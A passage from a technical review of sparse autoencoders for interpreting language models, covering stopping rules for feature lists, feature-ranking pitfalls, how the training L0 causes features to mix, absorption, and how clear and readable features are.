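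Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argued in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the random directions were too weak a baseline, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They instead used two baselines that were more realistic: the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, and the difference between two real activations from other texts. Across about 2 million tokens, SAE errors changed the predictions about as much as these baselines did, on average. The match was close at layer 6 for SAEs of every sparsity, but it varied considerably between layers.

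So the errors probably aren't unusually harmful for their size. However, the reply doesn't justify the noise assumption. An SAE error did about as much damage as an equally large step from one real activation towards another, which is a change in content. The Gaussian cutoffs assume noise that is equally strong in every direction, and in both experiments the residual did more damage than that kind of noise.

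Some residuals may still be small enough to ignore. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) rotated real activations in random directions and found that the model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. A residual with 10% of an activation's squared length corresponds to a rotation of about 18°, well within that range. But they tested only an early layer and ten-token texts.

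Engels and colleagues found no such plateau in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the residual back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost prediction accuracy returned. Each part recovered accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more. If the residual had mostly been inside a plateau, adding back either part would have made little difference.

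### What this does to the stopping rules

The rules that use σ are affected most, because no single σ exists for a layer. The expected length of the residual depends on both the token and the dictionary, since a larger dictionary turns some of the "noise" into features. An analyst could use the linear predictor to set a separate tolerance for each activation, and treat a residual much longer than predicted as a warning. But this would allow the largest residuals on the tokens that the SAE usually reconstructs worst. Larger SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly as smaller ones do, so switching to a larger dictionary wouldn't remove the problem.

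A different problem with significance tests is that they keep detecting structure after every correct feature has been selected. Suppose an activation contains a concept of strength 20σ that is missing from the dictionary, and four mutually orthogonal features each overlap with it by 0.5. Each has an inner product of 10σ with the residual, more than twice the 4.4σ cutoff. OMP would add all four, and together they would reconstruct the missing concept perfectly. The reader would then see four concepts that are not present in the activation. The tests would be working as designed, since each feature matches the residual better than chance.

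Information criteria would also include these four features, because each reduces the residual by far more than the penalty it adds. Description length is easier to justify as a criterion because it does not assume that the residual is noise. Four features may well be the shortest way to encode a concept that the dictionary lacks, but that is not evidence that their labels are right.

All of these rules also measure the remainder only by its size, which doesn't show whether the model uses it.

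### A small feature that decides the answer

Suppose an activation is 10d₁ + 5d₂ + d₃, with the three features at right angles, and the model answers "yes" when a score m is above zero. One unit of d₁ adds 0.1 to the score, one unit of d₂ subtracts 0.4, and one unit of d₃ adds 3. The features therefore contribute +1, −2 and +3, so the score is 2 and the model answers "yes".

| Features kept | Share of squared length | Score | Answer | Faithfulness |
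|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 79.4% | 1 | yes | 0.5 |
| d₁, d₂ | 99.2% | −1 | no | −0.5 |
| d₃ | 0.8% | 3 | yes | 1.5 |
| d₁, d₂, d₃ | 100% | 2 | yes | 1 |

A rule that tolerates 5% unexplained squared length stops after d₁ and d₂. These two features explain more than 99% of the squared length but give the wrong answer, because the remaining 0.8% determines it. The maximum-correlation rule would keep d₃ only if σ were below about 0.23.

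### Stopping when the behaviour returns

Alternatively, the analyst can choose the number of features by their effect on the model's output. The analyst inserts the partial reconstruction in place of the original activation, runs the remaining layers, and keeps adding features until the output is within a tolerance of the original. This tests whether the residual matters for the chosen output, rather than how large it is.

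The most common measure is loss recovered. With L for the model's average prediction loss, O'Neill and colleagues define it as

loss recovered = 1 − (L(reconstruction) − L(original)) / (L(zeros) − L(original)).

This is the faithfulness formula from the first section, with negative loss as the performance measure and an all-zero activation as the baseline. As with GPT-4's 98.2%, the score depends heavily on the baseline, so the baseline can change where the rule stops.

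The table applies the formula to the TopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, using two invented baselines, one that raises the loss by 10 and one that raises it by 5.

| Features | Rise in loss | Loss recovered, baseline of 10 | Loss recovered, baseline of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.344 | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| 80 | 0.125 | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| 640 | 0.031 | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Reaching the 98% target takes 80 features with the first baseline and 640 with the second. Setting a tolerance on the rise in loss seems better because that rise doesn't depend on a baseline.

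For a single activation, the loss is also a poor guide, because it depends only on the probability of the token that came next. If the original model gave that token a probability of 0.2 and the reconstruction raises it to 0.3, loss recovered exceeds 100% even though the reconstruction has changed the prediction. KL divergence compares the whole distribution, so it counts an accidental improvement as a change. The analyst should also check the predictions at later tokens, since attention can carry information forward from this activation.

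When the analyst cares about one particular behaviour, m can measure that directly, such as the preference for a plural verb over a singular one. Marks and colleagues measure faithfulness on such tasks by keeping the chosen features and replacing the others with their average values. They measure completeness by doing the reverse:

completeness = (m(left out) − m(baseline)) / (m(original) − m(baseline)).

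This test sets the chosen features to their average values and leaves everything else unchanged, so the ideal score is 0. For a single activation, "everything else" has to include the residual. Leaving it out would mean assuming that the residual doesn't matter, which is what the test is meant to check.

In the yes-or-no example, with zeros as the baseline, keeping d₁ and d₂ gives a faithfulness score of −0.5 and a completeness score of 1.5. The two scores sum to 1, as they always do when the contributions are additive. Completeness therefore adds information beyond faithfulness only when later layers respond nonlinearly, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

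Behaviour-based stopping can also fail. If the analyst adds features in order of strength, the answer is right after one feature, wrong after two and right again after three. An analyst who stops at the first correct answer would select only d₁ and attribute the "yes" to it, even though d₃ contributes three times as much. Requiring the score to match as well as the answer would avoid this mistake, but the analyst would still miss two omitted features that cancel each other out.

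Training an SAE to preserve behaviour has a similar weakness on a larger scale. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Braun and colleagues on end-to-end SAEs, which learn to reproduce the model's output. At the same L0, these SAEs raised the model's loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did. But SAEs trained only on the output learned different features from different random starting points, and they caused later layers to compute the answer differently than in the original model. Braun and colleagues reduced the change in later layers by also training the SAE to reproduce those layers' activations. An analyst could add a check on later-layer activations to a stopping rule.

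### Ranking features by their effect

Behaviour-based stopping also needs an order in which to add features. Most SAE rules use the strength z_j, or the score that precedes it. The alternative is to rank each feature by how much the output changes when the analyst removes it:

effect of feature j = m(reconstruction) − m(reconstruction without z_j d_j) ≈ z_j (g · d_j).

The vector g is the gradient of m, which gives the rate at which m changes as the activation moves in each direction. Computing the effects of removing features exactly takes a separate run of the model for every feature, while the approximation takes one backward pass for all of them. The approximation can be badly wrong if removing a feature moves the activation far enough for g to change.

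In the yes-or-no example, ranking by strength gives d₁, d₂, d₃, and ranking by the size of the effect reverses that order. Trained SAEs contain similar mismatches. In a case study by Braun and colleagues, which the same survey describes, an ordinary SAE had 593 features clustered around one high-variance direction. Replacing the model's values along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the output after the first token. An end-to-end SAE, which was also trained to match later activations, had two features for that direction.

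A feature can also matter without promoting any particular token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes features in the last layer of Gemma-2-2B that represent a component of the activation that is large but has little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one pair of them still made the model's predictions more certain, mainly by changing how the final normalisation step rescaled the activation. Calculating only each feature's direct contribution to the output would miss this effect, so measuring it requires running the rest of the model.

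Ranking by effect has a more serious problem in models with massive activations, where the top-ranked features often don't reappear when the SAE is retrained. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each of ten models, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. They removed features one at a time and listed the 50 whose removal raised the loss most. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of these 50 had no close match in another SAE for the same model. Of 50 features picked at random, 19 to 27 would have lacked a match.

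Delisle and Tan trace this to the dominant direction, the first principal component. An SAE can reconstruct it with one feature, or with several that point partly along it and cancel one another in other directions. Suppose the activation is (8, 0), and the SAE reconstructs it as 5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 5 × (0.8, −0.6). Removing the second feature leaves (4, 3). The first coordinate is halved, and the second is 3 instead of 0. In the four models where they tested this, errors outside the dominant direction accounted for 88 to 100% of the damage. The "most important" features therefore mattered mostly because of how the SAE builds its reconstruction.

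This problem mostly doesn't affect Gemma-2-2B, where 87% of the top 50 features had a match. For the other models, Delisle and Tan suggest leaving out of the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. This excluded less than 4% of the features in use and raised the share of the top 50 with a match to between 77.5% and 96%. It also made the ranking more useful for changing behaviour. When they used five of the top 50 features to switch the verb that Pythia-1.4B preferred, without responding to an irrelevant noun, the success rate rose from 0% to 31.9%, but on GPT-2 it rose only to 9%.

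The result also depends on what replaces a removed feature. In GPT-2, instead of using zero, Delisle and Tan tried giving each active feature a strength drawn from its values on other tokens. Even without the correction, 83% of the top 50 then had a match. In Pythia-1.4B the figure was only 27.5%, so changing the replacement isn't a reliable fix.

### Which information survives reconstruction

Both kinds of ranking concern the features in the sum. Separate work uses linear probes, also called readouts, to test what someone can still learn from the reconstruction as a whole.

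Deshpande proves that the size of the residual and the number of features don't determine what the residual contains. For example, suppose two SAEs each reconstruct the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), using one feature per activation. One SAE returns (1.5, 0) for the first activation and reconstructs the second exactly, while the other reconstructs the first exactly and returns (0, 1.5) for the second. Both have a total squared error of 0.25, but they distort different readouts.

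He also shows why squared error undervalues small directions. When a reconstruction can keep only a limited number of directions, the squared error from omitting one equals v, its total squared size over the dataset. The average damage to readouts is instead

(v / (v + c))²,

where c is the strength of a penalty that keeps the readout's weights small. With c = 0.1, omitting a direction with v = 100 does 0.998 units of damage, and omitting one with v = 1 does 0.83. By squared error, the first direction is worth 100 times as much as the second. For readouts, the two are worth almost the same.

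Deshpande trained SAEs to preserve readouts, with uneven results. They did noticeably better than ordinary SAEs on 67 to 69% of random targets and noticeably worse on 9 to 10%. When he inserted their reconstructions into GPT-2 small, the KL divergence from the original predictions on ordinary web text was about 1 to 3% lower than with ordinary SAEs. However, the model's accuracy on 2,048 prompts of the "Mary and John" kind was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower. A stopping rule that checks only average predictions could therefore accept a reconstruction that damages the behaviour the analyst cares about.

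The text used to train the SAE may matter more than the training objective. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes how Makelov and colleagues tested reconstructions on the same kind of prompt. They checked whether a reconstruction preserved the behaviour, whether removing the reconstructed part destroyed it, and whether editing two features could change the answer as intended. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts did nearly as well as a dictionary they had built from known properties of the task, while SAEs trained on general text did worse on all three tests. The general SAEs were also tuned less, so part of the gap may be due to tuning.

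## How the training budget shapes the features available

A stopping rule can only choose among the directions in the dictionary, and those directions depend on how many features the SAE could use per activation during training. Ten features from an SAE trained at an L0 of 20 are more likely to be blends of several concepts than ten from an SAE trained at an L0 of 200, even though the two explanations may look alike. Choosing a different k for this activation won't separate the blended concepts.

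*Sparse but Wrong*, by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, argues that the training L0 has a correct value and that most public SAEs have an L0 below it. Most other papers treat the training L0 as a free choice.

### Training with too few features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with artificial activations. They built these from known features at right angles to one another, and therefore also knew the true L0, the average number of features present per activation.

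The smallest model had five features, each present 40% of the time, so an average of two were present at a time (a true L0 of 2). One of them, f₀, tended to occur together with the other four. An SAE trained at an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. Another SAE started from the correct directions but drifted away from them when trained at an L0 of 1.8, and its directions for the other four features each gained a component of f₀. If f₀ instead tended to be absent when the others were present, that component was negative.

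A feature that contains negative components of other concepts could be especially confusing in a language model, where most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" feature with a small negative "Harry Potter" component.

A larger model had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. SAEs trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. At an L0 of 18, some directions were mixtures but many were still correct, while at 5 every direction was affected.

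The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary when limited to five features per activation. Training to minimise squared error therefore pushes the SAE towards the mixed dictionary. A researcher who compares SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, as most papers do, will also choose the mixed dictionary.

### Why squared error rewards mixing

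Suppose two features, f₁ and f₂, are at right angles and have strength 1 when present. In 40% of activations only f₁ is present, in another 40% both are, and in the remaining 20% neither is. The SAE can use at most one feature per activation.

If it uses f₁, the error is 0 when f₁ is alone and 1 when both are present, because f₂ is missing, for an average of 0.4. Replacing f₁ with a blend of 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, rescaled to length 1, raises the error to 0.31 when f₁ is alone but lowers it to 0.08 when both are present, so the average drops to 0.154.

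This example from the paper keeps the SAE's other feature fixed at f₂, where it is never used. If training could also change that feature, one feature equal to f₁ and another that blends f₁ and f₂ equally would reconstruct every activation perfectly, so one of the two would still be a mixture.

The same pressure exists with any number of features. Tilting the direction for f₁ slightly towards f₂ gives f₁ + εf₂, rescaled to length 1. This lowers the error by about 2ε when f₂ is present but the budget leaves it out, and raises it by only about ε² when f₂ is absent. With ε = 0.1, the error falls by 0.198 in the first case and rises by 0.0099 in the second, so the tilt reduces the total error if f₂ is left out more than once for every 20 times it is absent. A smaller tilt reduces the total error even when f₂ is left out less often. The correct dictionary is therefore unstable whenever some activations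 contain more features than the budget allows.

The proof predicts positive mixing between any features that sometimes occur together, but the trained SAEs showed no mixing between uncorrelated features and negative mixing between negatively correlated ones. This is probably because the proof leaves out the constant b. If b supplies the average amount of an omitted feature, the other directions only have to correct for how much more or less common that feature is when they are active.

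Raising the budget later in training may not correct features learned when it was too low. In the 50-feature model, SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and gradually moved down to 11 still learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many incorrect ones.

### Dictionaries that are too narrow

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) had already described a similar problem in SAEs with fewer features than the data contains. Such an SAE merges pieces of correlated features to reduce its error, which the paper calls feature hedging. Narrower SAEs do this more, and *Sparse but Wrong* treats a low L0 as another cause.

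The two causes interact. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 features on the 50-feature model, the directions were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. Even then, the directions contained pieces of features the dictionary had no room for. The correct L0 therefore depends on the dictionary's width as well as the model, and should generally be higher for a wider dictionary.

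### Looking for mixing in the dictionary

With a real model, nobody can compare the dictionary with the true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for a side effect of mixing instead. If many directions each contain a piece of the same feature, they are more similar to one another than they would otherwise be.

An early form of the method scored how strongly the dictionary's directions project onto training activations. The final version of the paper uses a simpler score based on the directions alone:

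1. Train several SAEs of the same width at different L0s.
2. In each SAE, rescale every direction d_j to length 1.
3. Compute |d_i · d_j| for every pair of features and take the average.
4. Plot this average against L0 and look for the lowest point, or for the "elbow" just before it shoots up at low L0.

To see why this works, suppose each direction is a pure feature plus a share γ of one common feature. Two such directions then overlap by γ², so γ = 0.3 gives an overlap of 0.09, well above the 0.017 typical of random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2304 dimensions. In the toy models, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0.

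The score may barely change when mixing affects only part of the dictionary. If a tenth of the features each took a share of 0.3, only 1% of the pairs would be affected, and the average would rise by less than 0.001. The score also works only if the true features are nearly at right angles. If "bird" and "animal" overlap in the model, the correct dictionary won't have the lowest possible score.

### The estimate of about 200

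Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. For both models, the elbow was at an L0 of around 200. They also used sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can recognise a property of a text from a handful of SAE features. Average probing performance across more than 100 tasks was also best around that L0.

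This agreement is the best evidence for the estimate, because the overlap score doesn't use the probing tasks' labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested several measures of SAE quality and found that a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable. This version could distinguish SAEs with clearly different designs and budgets, but was poor at distinguishing small variations on one design. So it can probably show that an L0 of 20 is too low, but not whether 200 is better than 250.

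The overlap score isn't precise either. On the Llama model, it had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a long range above the elbow, which contained its lowest point. On layer 12, the minimum was at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the score mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong.

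There may also be no single L0 that suits every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected training activations onto each direction in the layer 12 BatchTopK SAEs. A direction that represents one feature should give values near zero on most activations, while a direction that mixes several gives larger positive and negative values. The values spread widely at L0s of 10 and 2,000 and much less at 200. At an L0 of 750, most were even closer to zero, but a second group of values appeared above 10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some features and too low for others.

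JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each feature, performed better at high L0 in the probing tests. In the toy model, its L0 also stayed near the correct value over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

### Absorption and splitting

An SAE can also mix a general concept into a more specific one, which is called absorption. Suppose the word "short" produces an activation with two features, "starts with S" and "short". The SAE can use one feature instead of two by adding the "starts with S" direction to its "short" feature and leaving the general feature off. The general feature then seems to mean "starts with S" but doesn't activate on "short", and perhaps not on many other S words. A reader who sees it missing from the list could wrongly conclude that the model isn't representing the first letter.

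Stępień and colleagues measured feature absorption and splitting in the Gemma-2-2B SAEs from the running example. The standard test uses the first letters of words. The absorption score is roughly the share of a letter feature's role that more specific features have taken over, and the splitting score is the average number of features per letter. The table includes Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries in which the first features must reconstruct the activation on their own. This encourages those first features to learn general concepts.

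| Target k | Absorption, BatchTopK | Absorption, TopK | Absorption, SoftSAE | Absorption, Matryoshka | Splitting, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.105 | 2.885 |
| 40 | 0.267 | 0.275 | 0.226 | 0.056 | 1.808 |
| 80 | 0.116 | 0.159 | 0.093 | 0.015 | 1.038 |
| 160 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 1.038 |
| 320 | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.029 | 0.110 | 1.308 |

As BatchTopK's training budget rises from 20 to 80 features, absorption falls by almost two thirds and splitting falls from nearly three features per letter to about one. The share of variance explained rises only from 83% to 88%, so someone looking at that measure alone would see little sign of how much the dictionary had changed.

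At an L0 of 320, Matryoshka's absorption rises sharply and BatchTopK's splitting gets somewhat worse. This would fit a best L0 in the low hundreds, but absorption in TopK and SoftSAE is still falling at 320. The paper reports no spread across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. A splitting score of 1.038 means 27 features for 26 letters, one more than the minimum.

An SAE's design matters about as much as its training budget. A Matryoshka SAE trained with 20 features per activation had less absorption than a BatchTopK SAE trained with 80.

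A high price per feature can also have the opposite effect and make a general feature replace specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens for a family such as "fruit", with "apple", "banana" and "pear" as members. Each member's direction is the family direction, of length 1, plus a part of its own of size α, and the members' own parts are at right angles to one another. If m members are present, the SAE can list all m and reconstruct the activation exactly, or list only the family and leave a squared error of mα². With a price of λ per feature, listing only the family is cheaper when

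λ ≥ α² m / (m − 1).

When two members are present, the risk inflation penalty (λ = 19.4σ² for Gemma-2-2B) favors the family feature if α is below about 3.1σ. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on artificial data, the switch came within one budget step of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries contained both the family direction and the members' own parts, a combination the formula doesn't cover.

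### Whether a real model has a true L0

In the toy models, a feature is either present or absent, so the true L0 is the average number of features present. If the features of a real activation fade gradually, as in the earlier example with strengths of 100σ/j, there is no true L0. Every practical budget is then too low, and some pressure to mix features always remains.

Despite this objection, a weaker version of the idea of a best L0 may still hold. In the proof, the pressure to mix two features is proportional to the product of their strengths and to how often the budget leaves one of them out, so omitting very weak features does little harm. A broad range of budgets could be high enough to limit mixing among the strong features, which would fit the flat region on Gemma-2-2B better than a single correct number does.

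Setting the right L0 isn't enough to recover the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment with 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them present at a time. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with the correct width and L0 explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. This is a very hard case. OMP would need about 320 dimensions to find the right 20 features reliably, by Fletcher and Rangan's formula, even with the correct dictionary. The task wasn't impossible, though, since a TopK SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly in one version of the experiment.

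Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created a more realistic test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The features had hierarchies and correlations, and about 34 were present at a time. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features at L0s from 15 to 45 and checked whether each SAE feature was active when its closest true feature was present. At higher L0s, the SAE features missed fewer occurrences but gave more false alarms. The best score combining both kinds of error was about 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on labelled examples.

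Even with known features, the best L0 depends partly on whether misses or false alarms matter more. An L0 of 25 seemed to suit most of the SAEs. This is below the true L0 of 34, as expected for a dictionary with a quarter of the features.

The Gemma-2-2B estimate of about 200 came from dictionaries with 32,768 features, so the best L0 for the 16,384-feature SAEs in the running example may be lower.

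### The conflict with penalties that favour a few dozen

The stricter information criteria and description length selected about 20 to 40 features on the Gemma-2-2B averages, far fewer than 200.

The budget of 200 features per activation applies to training, so an analyst can train an SAE at 200 and then explain an activation with 30 of its features. This removes much of the conflict between a large training budget and a short explanation. In the toy model, the correct dictionary reconstructs activations badly when limited to five features, but all five directions it uses are real. The SAE trained at five has a much lower error, and the features it lists are mixtures of real directions.

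The toy model also suggests that the earlier counts are too low. They came from separately trained SAEs, and the ones with few features had probably reduced their error by mixing. This makes the first 20 features look better than they should and leaves less error for later features to remove. If both kinds of dictionary reach almost zero error at 11 features in the toy model, each feature after the fifth removes an average of 0.81 from the error of the correct dictionary, but only 0.46 along the series of separately trained SAEs. A penalty of 0.6 per feature would therefore limit the count to five along that series but allow more with the correct dictionary.

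Applying the criteria to single activations, with one dictionary trained on a budget of about 200 features per activation, would show how large this effect is in Gemma-2-2B. The result could well be more than a few dozen features, though there is no reason to expect exactly 200.

### Trimming the list from an existing SAE

Many people will use a public SAE rather than train their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that L0 values below 100 were very common among the public SAEs whose L0 they could look up, even for large models.

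If an SAE was trained at a low L0, its directions may mix several concepts, and changing the length of the feature list doesn't separate them. When an analyst cuts a list from 50 features to the strongest 10, each of the ten may still contain pieces of other concepts, including some whose features were just removed. Balagansky and colleagues found that reconstructions from BatchTopK SAEs trained with at most 128 features kept improving when up to 512 were allowed. A longer list can therefore shrink the residual, but it still draws on the same dictionary.

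Mixed directions also affect tests that remove or amplify a listed feature, because each change alters several concepts at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this is partly why steering models with SAE features often works poorly. Steering with a feature that blends "dog", "cat", "bird" and "fish" could push the model towards an activation that no real text produces.

Trimming the feature list is safer with an SAE trained near the elbow for its width. The shorter list leaves out some concepts, but the remaining features are less likely to blend several together. The analyst should still refit their strengths. A general feature missing from the list may also have been absorbed into a more specific one, so its absence is weak evidence that the activation lacks the concept, particularly in a BatchTopK or TopK SAE trained with a budget of 20 or 40 features.

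SAEs designed for trimming may not avoid the problem. HierarchicalTopK trains on every budget from 1 to 128, and if the correct L0 is about 200, all of those budgets are low enough to reward mixing concepts in one feature. Its automated interpretability scores stayed good, but the labels used for such scores may leave out a second concept that makes up only a small part of a feature.

A good reconstruction from the trimmed list isn't evidence against mixing either. In the SynthSAEBench tests, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs using matching pursuit explained the most variance but were poor at recovering the true features. When the true features overlapped more, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well.

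## Whether readers can use a longer list

Even a list of real, unmixed features is useful only if someone can read it. That depends partly on the list's length, which is all that counting bits measures. It also depends on how clear each feature is and whether the same features would appear if the wording changed.

### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested explanations of different lengths on 125 people recruited online. Each person saw ten photographs and explanations of how an image classifier distinguishes four kinds of scene. The explanations were weighted sums of named concepts such as "bed" and "sofa", much like a list of features with strengths. Participants marked which concepts they could see, a computer added up their weights for each kind of scene, and the participants guessed the classifier's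 answer. Three groups got 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth got example images instead.

| Explanation | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

People with longer lists recognised a smaller share of the concepts. They also spent less time on each one, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts and 2.2 seconds with 8, so they may have been rushing rather than reaching a limit. Their guesses were about equally good at every list length, and only slightly better than with example images.

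Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked which length people preferred, showing them how often explanations of each length gave the classifier's answer. Sixteen concepts was the most popular choice, with 33%, followed by 8 with 28% and 32 with 21%. Only 6% chose 64. The paper's recommendation to use fewer than 32 concepts seems sensible, but it rests more on preference and recognition than on any drop in correct guesses. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) compares its explanations with this study and reports that most have eight concepts or fewer. It cites eight as the length with the highest accuracy, but accuracy at eight was only 1.2 percentage points higher than at 32, with standard deviations above 20.

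The results apply only loosely to SAE explanations. Participants had to find concepts in a photograph, whereas an SAE list already contains the active features. A computer combined the concepts for them, but an auditor has to work out what the features mean together, and a long list probably causes the most difficulty at that step. The labels were also names of ordinary objects, while SAE labels can be wrong. Most participants had little experience of machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that developers debugging a model may accept a longer list in return for accuracy.

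Earlier work on other kinds of explanation supports the same conclusion. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) cites a 2019 study by Lage and colleagues in which longer sets of decision rules took more time and effort to use, and sometimes stopped people from drawing the right conclusions. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) cites research showing that people consider simple explanations better and more likely to be true. This is a problem for auditing, because a short list could be more convincing than a long one even when it omits important features.

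A language model can take in hundreds of labels at once, so limits measured on people may not apply to it. But a longer list gives any reader more chances to rely on a wrong label. If each label independently has a 90% chance of being right, a list of eight has a 43% chance of containing no wrong labels, and a list of 32 has a 3% chance.

### Scoring how clear a feature is

Researchers usually measure clarity with automated scoring. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, a language model writes an explanation of a feature from texts that activate it. A second model then uses the explanation to predict which of 14 unlabelled texts activate the feature, and the score reflects its accuracy. Four of these texts activate the feature, and the other 10 are random. If none of the random texts activate it, a model that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time, so an accuracy of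 80% is only about 9 percentage points better than always answering "no".

Gao and colleagues used a method that took less compute for their early finding that a higher L0 makes features harder to explain. They found the shortest piece of text that still activated a feature, then checked which of its tokens could change without turning the feature off, which gave them a pattern of tokens with wildcards. This is a narrow test of clarity, since a feature for sarcasm would score poorly even if any reader could recognise it.

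Besides making single features better at predicting known properties of a text, a higher L0 made their effects more specific, so that removing one affected fewer of the model's possible output tokens. To measure this, Gao and colleagues took the changes in the token scores over the next few positions and computed

(Σ |change|)² / Σ change².

If removing a feature changes m scores equally and leaves the rest unchanged, this measure equals m. For the SAEs on GPT-2 small, it was 10–14% of all the scores, compared with 60% for removing a single coordinate of the activation. Effects became more specific as k increased, but this trend reversed at k = 512, which is close to the model's 768 coordinates. Below that point, features that are harder to describe can still have more specific effects.

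### Clarity at different budgets

Later measurements mostly show that features become less clear as the training budget rises, as Balagansky and colleagues found for TopK and BatchTopK. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o rated 100 features from each SAE, and TopK's average fell from over 4.0 at an L0 of 48 to about 3.7 at 72. The paper's own design stayed above 4.4 at every L0 tested, so the decline isn't inevitable.

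A long list can also come from several sparse dictionaries. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines SAEs that each keep their own limit on active features, and concludes that the total number of active features (L0) doesn't reliably indicate how interpretable they are. Clarity may suffer because of the limit used to train each SAE rather than the length of the combined list.

Training can also make features clearer without changing k. TopK training places no direct constraint on the scores of features outside the top k. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, add a penalty that pushes those scores towards zero, which trains each feature to score highly only where it is among the k strongest. The penalty applies only to features selected somewhere in the batch, because otherwise it could permanently switch off rarely used features.

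They tested this on three vision models. Their clarity score measures the similarity among the images that most strongly activate a feature. The table shows the results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Vision model | k | Variance explained, TopK | Clarity, TopK | Clarity with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 | 0.775 | 0.498 | 0.526 |
| CLIP | 128 | 0.873 | 0.424 | 0.444 |
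| SigLIP2 | 32 | 0.774 | 0.586 | 0.594 |
| SigLIP2 | 128 | 0.871 | 0.560 | 0.580 |
| ViT | 32 | 0.776 | 0.346 | 0.474 |
| ViT | 128 | 0.839 | 0.155 | 0.193 |

The penalty left reconstruction almost unchanged. In five of six combinations of model and data, counting a second image collection, SAEs trained with the penalty at k = 64 scored higher than ordinary SAEs at k = 32. In those cases the penalty made up for doubling k.

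Jacquier and colleagues also tried penalising the sum of the scores divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. The square of this ratio is the effective count that Gao and colleagues used, so the penalty concentrates each activation on fewer features. The penalty improved clarity less, but it made reconstruction less dependent on keeping the same k after training.

Another of their measures, class purity, exaggerates the harm from a larger k. It is the share of a feature's activating images that belong to its most common class. For ViT it fell from 0.244 at k = 32 to 0.065 at k = 128. With 8,192 features and 50,000 validation images, the average feature is active on 195 images at k = 32 and 781 at k = 128. Each class has only 50 images, so a feature of average frequency can't have a purity above 0.256 at k = 32 or 0.064 at k = 128. Most of the fall could come from features being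 active more often, whether or not they mix concepts. Comparing SAEs with and without the penalty at the same k largely avoids this problem.

### How far to trust a feature's score

Automated scores are noisy for individual features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored roughly 250 features in each of two language models, then rescored them using a different random draw of activating texts. They measured agreement by the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features, which is 1 if every feature keeps its score. For detection, the kind of score that *SAEBench* uses, the share was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. For simulation, in which a language model predicts the feature's value on every token, it was about zero.

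For three of the four kinds of score, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten from another about as much as expected by chance. Paraphrasing the explanations had much less effect, and agreement for detection was 0.82 and 0.93.

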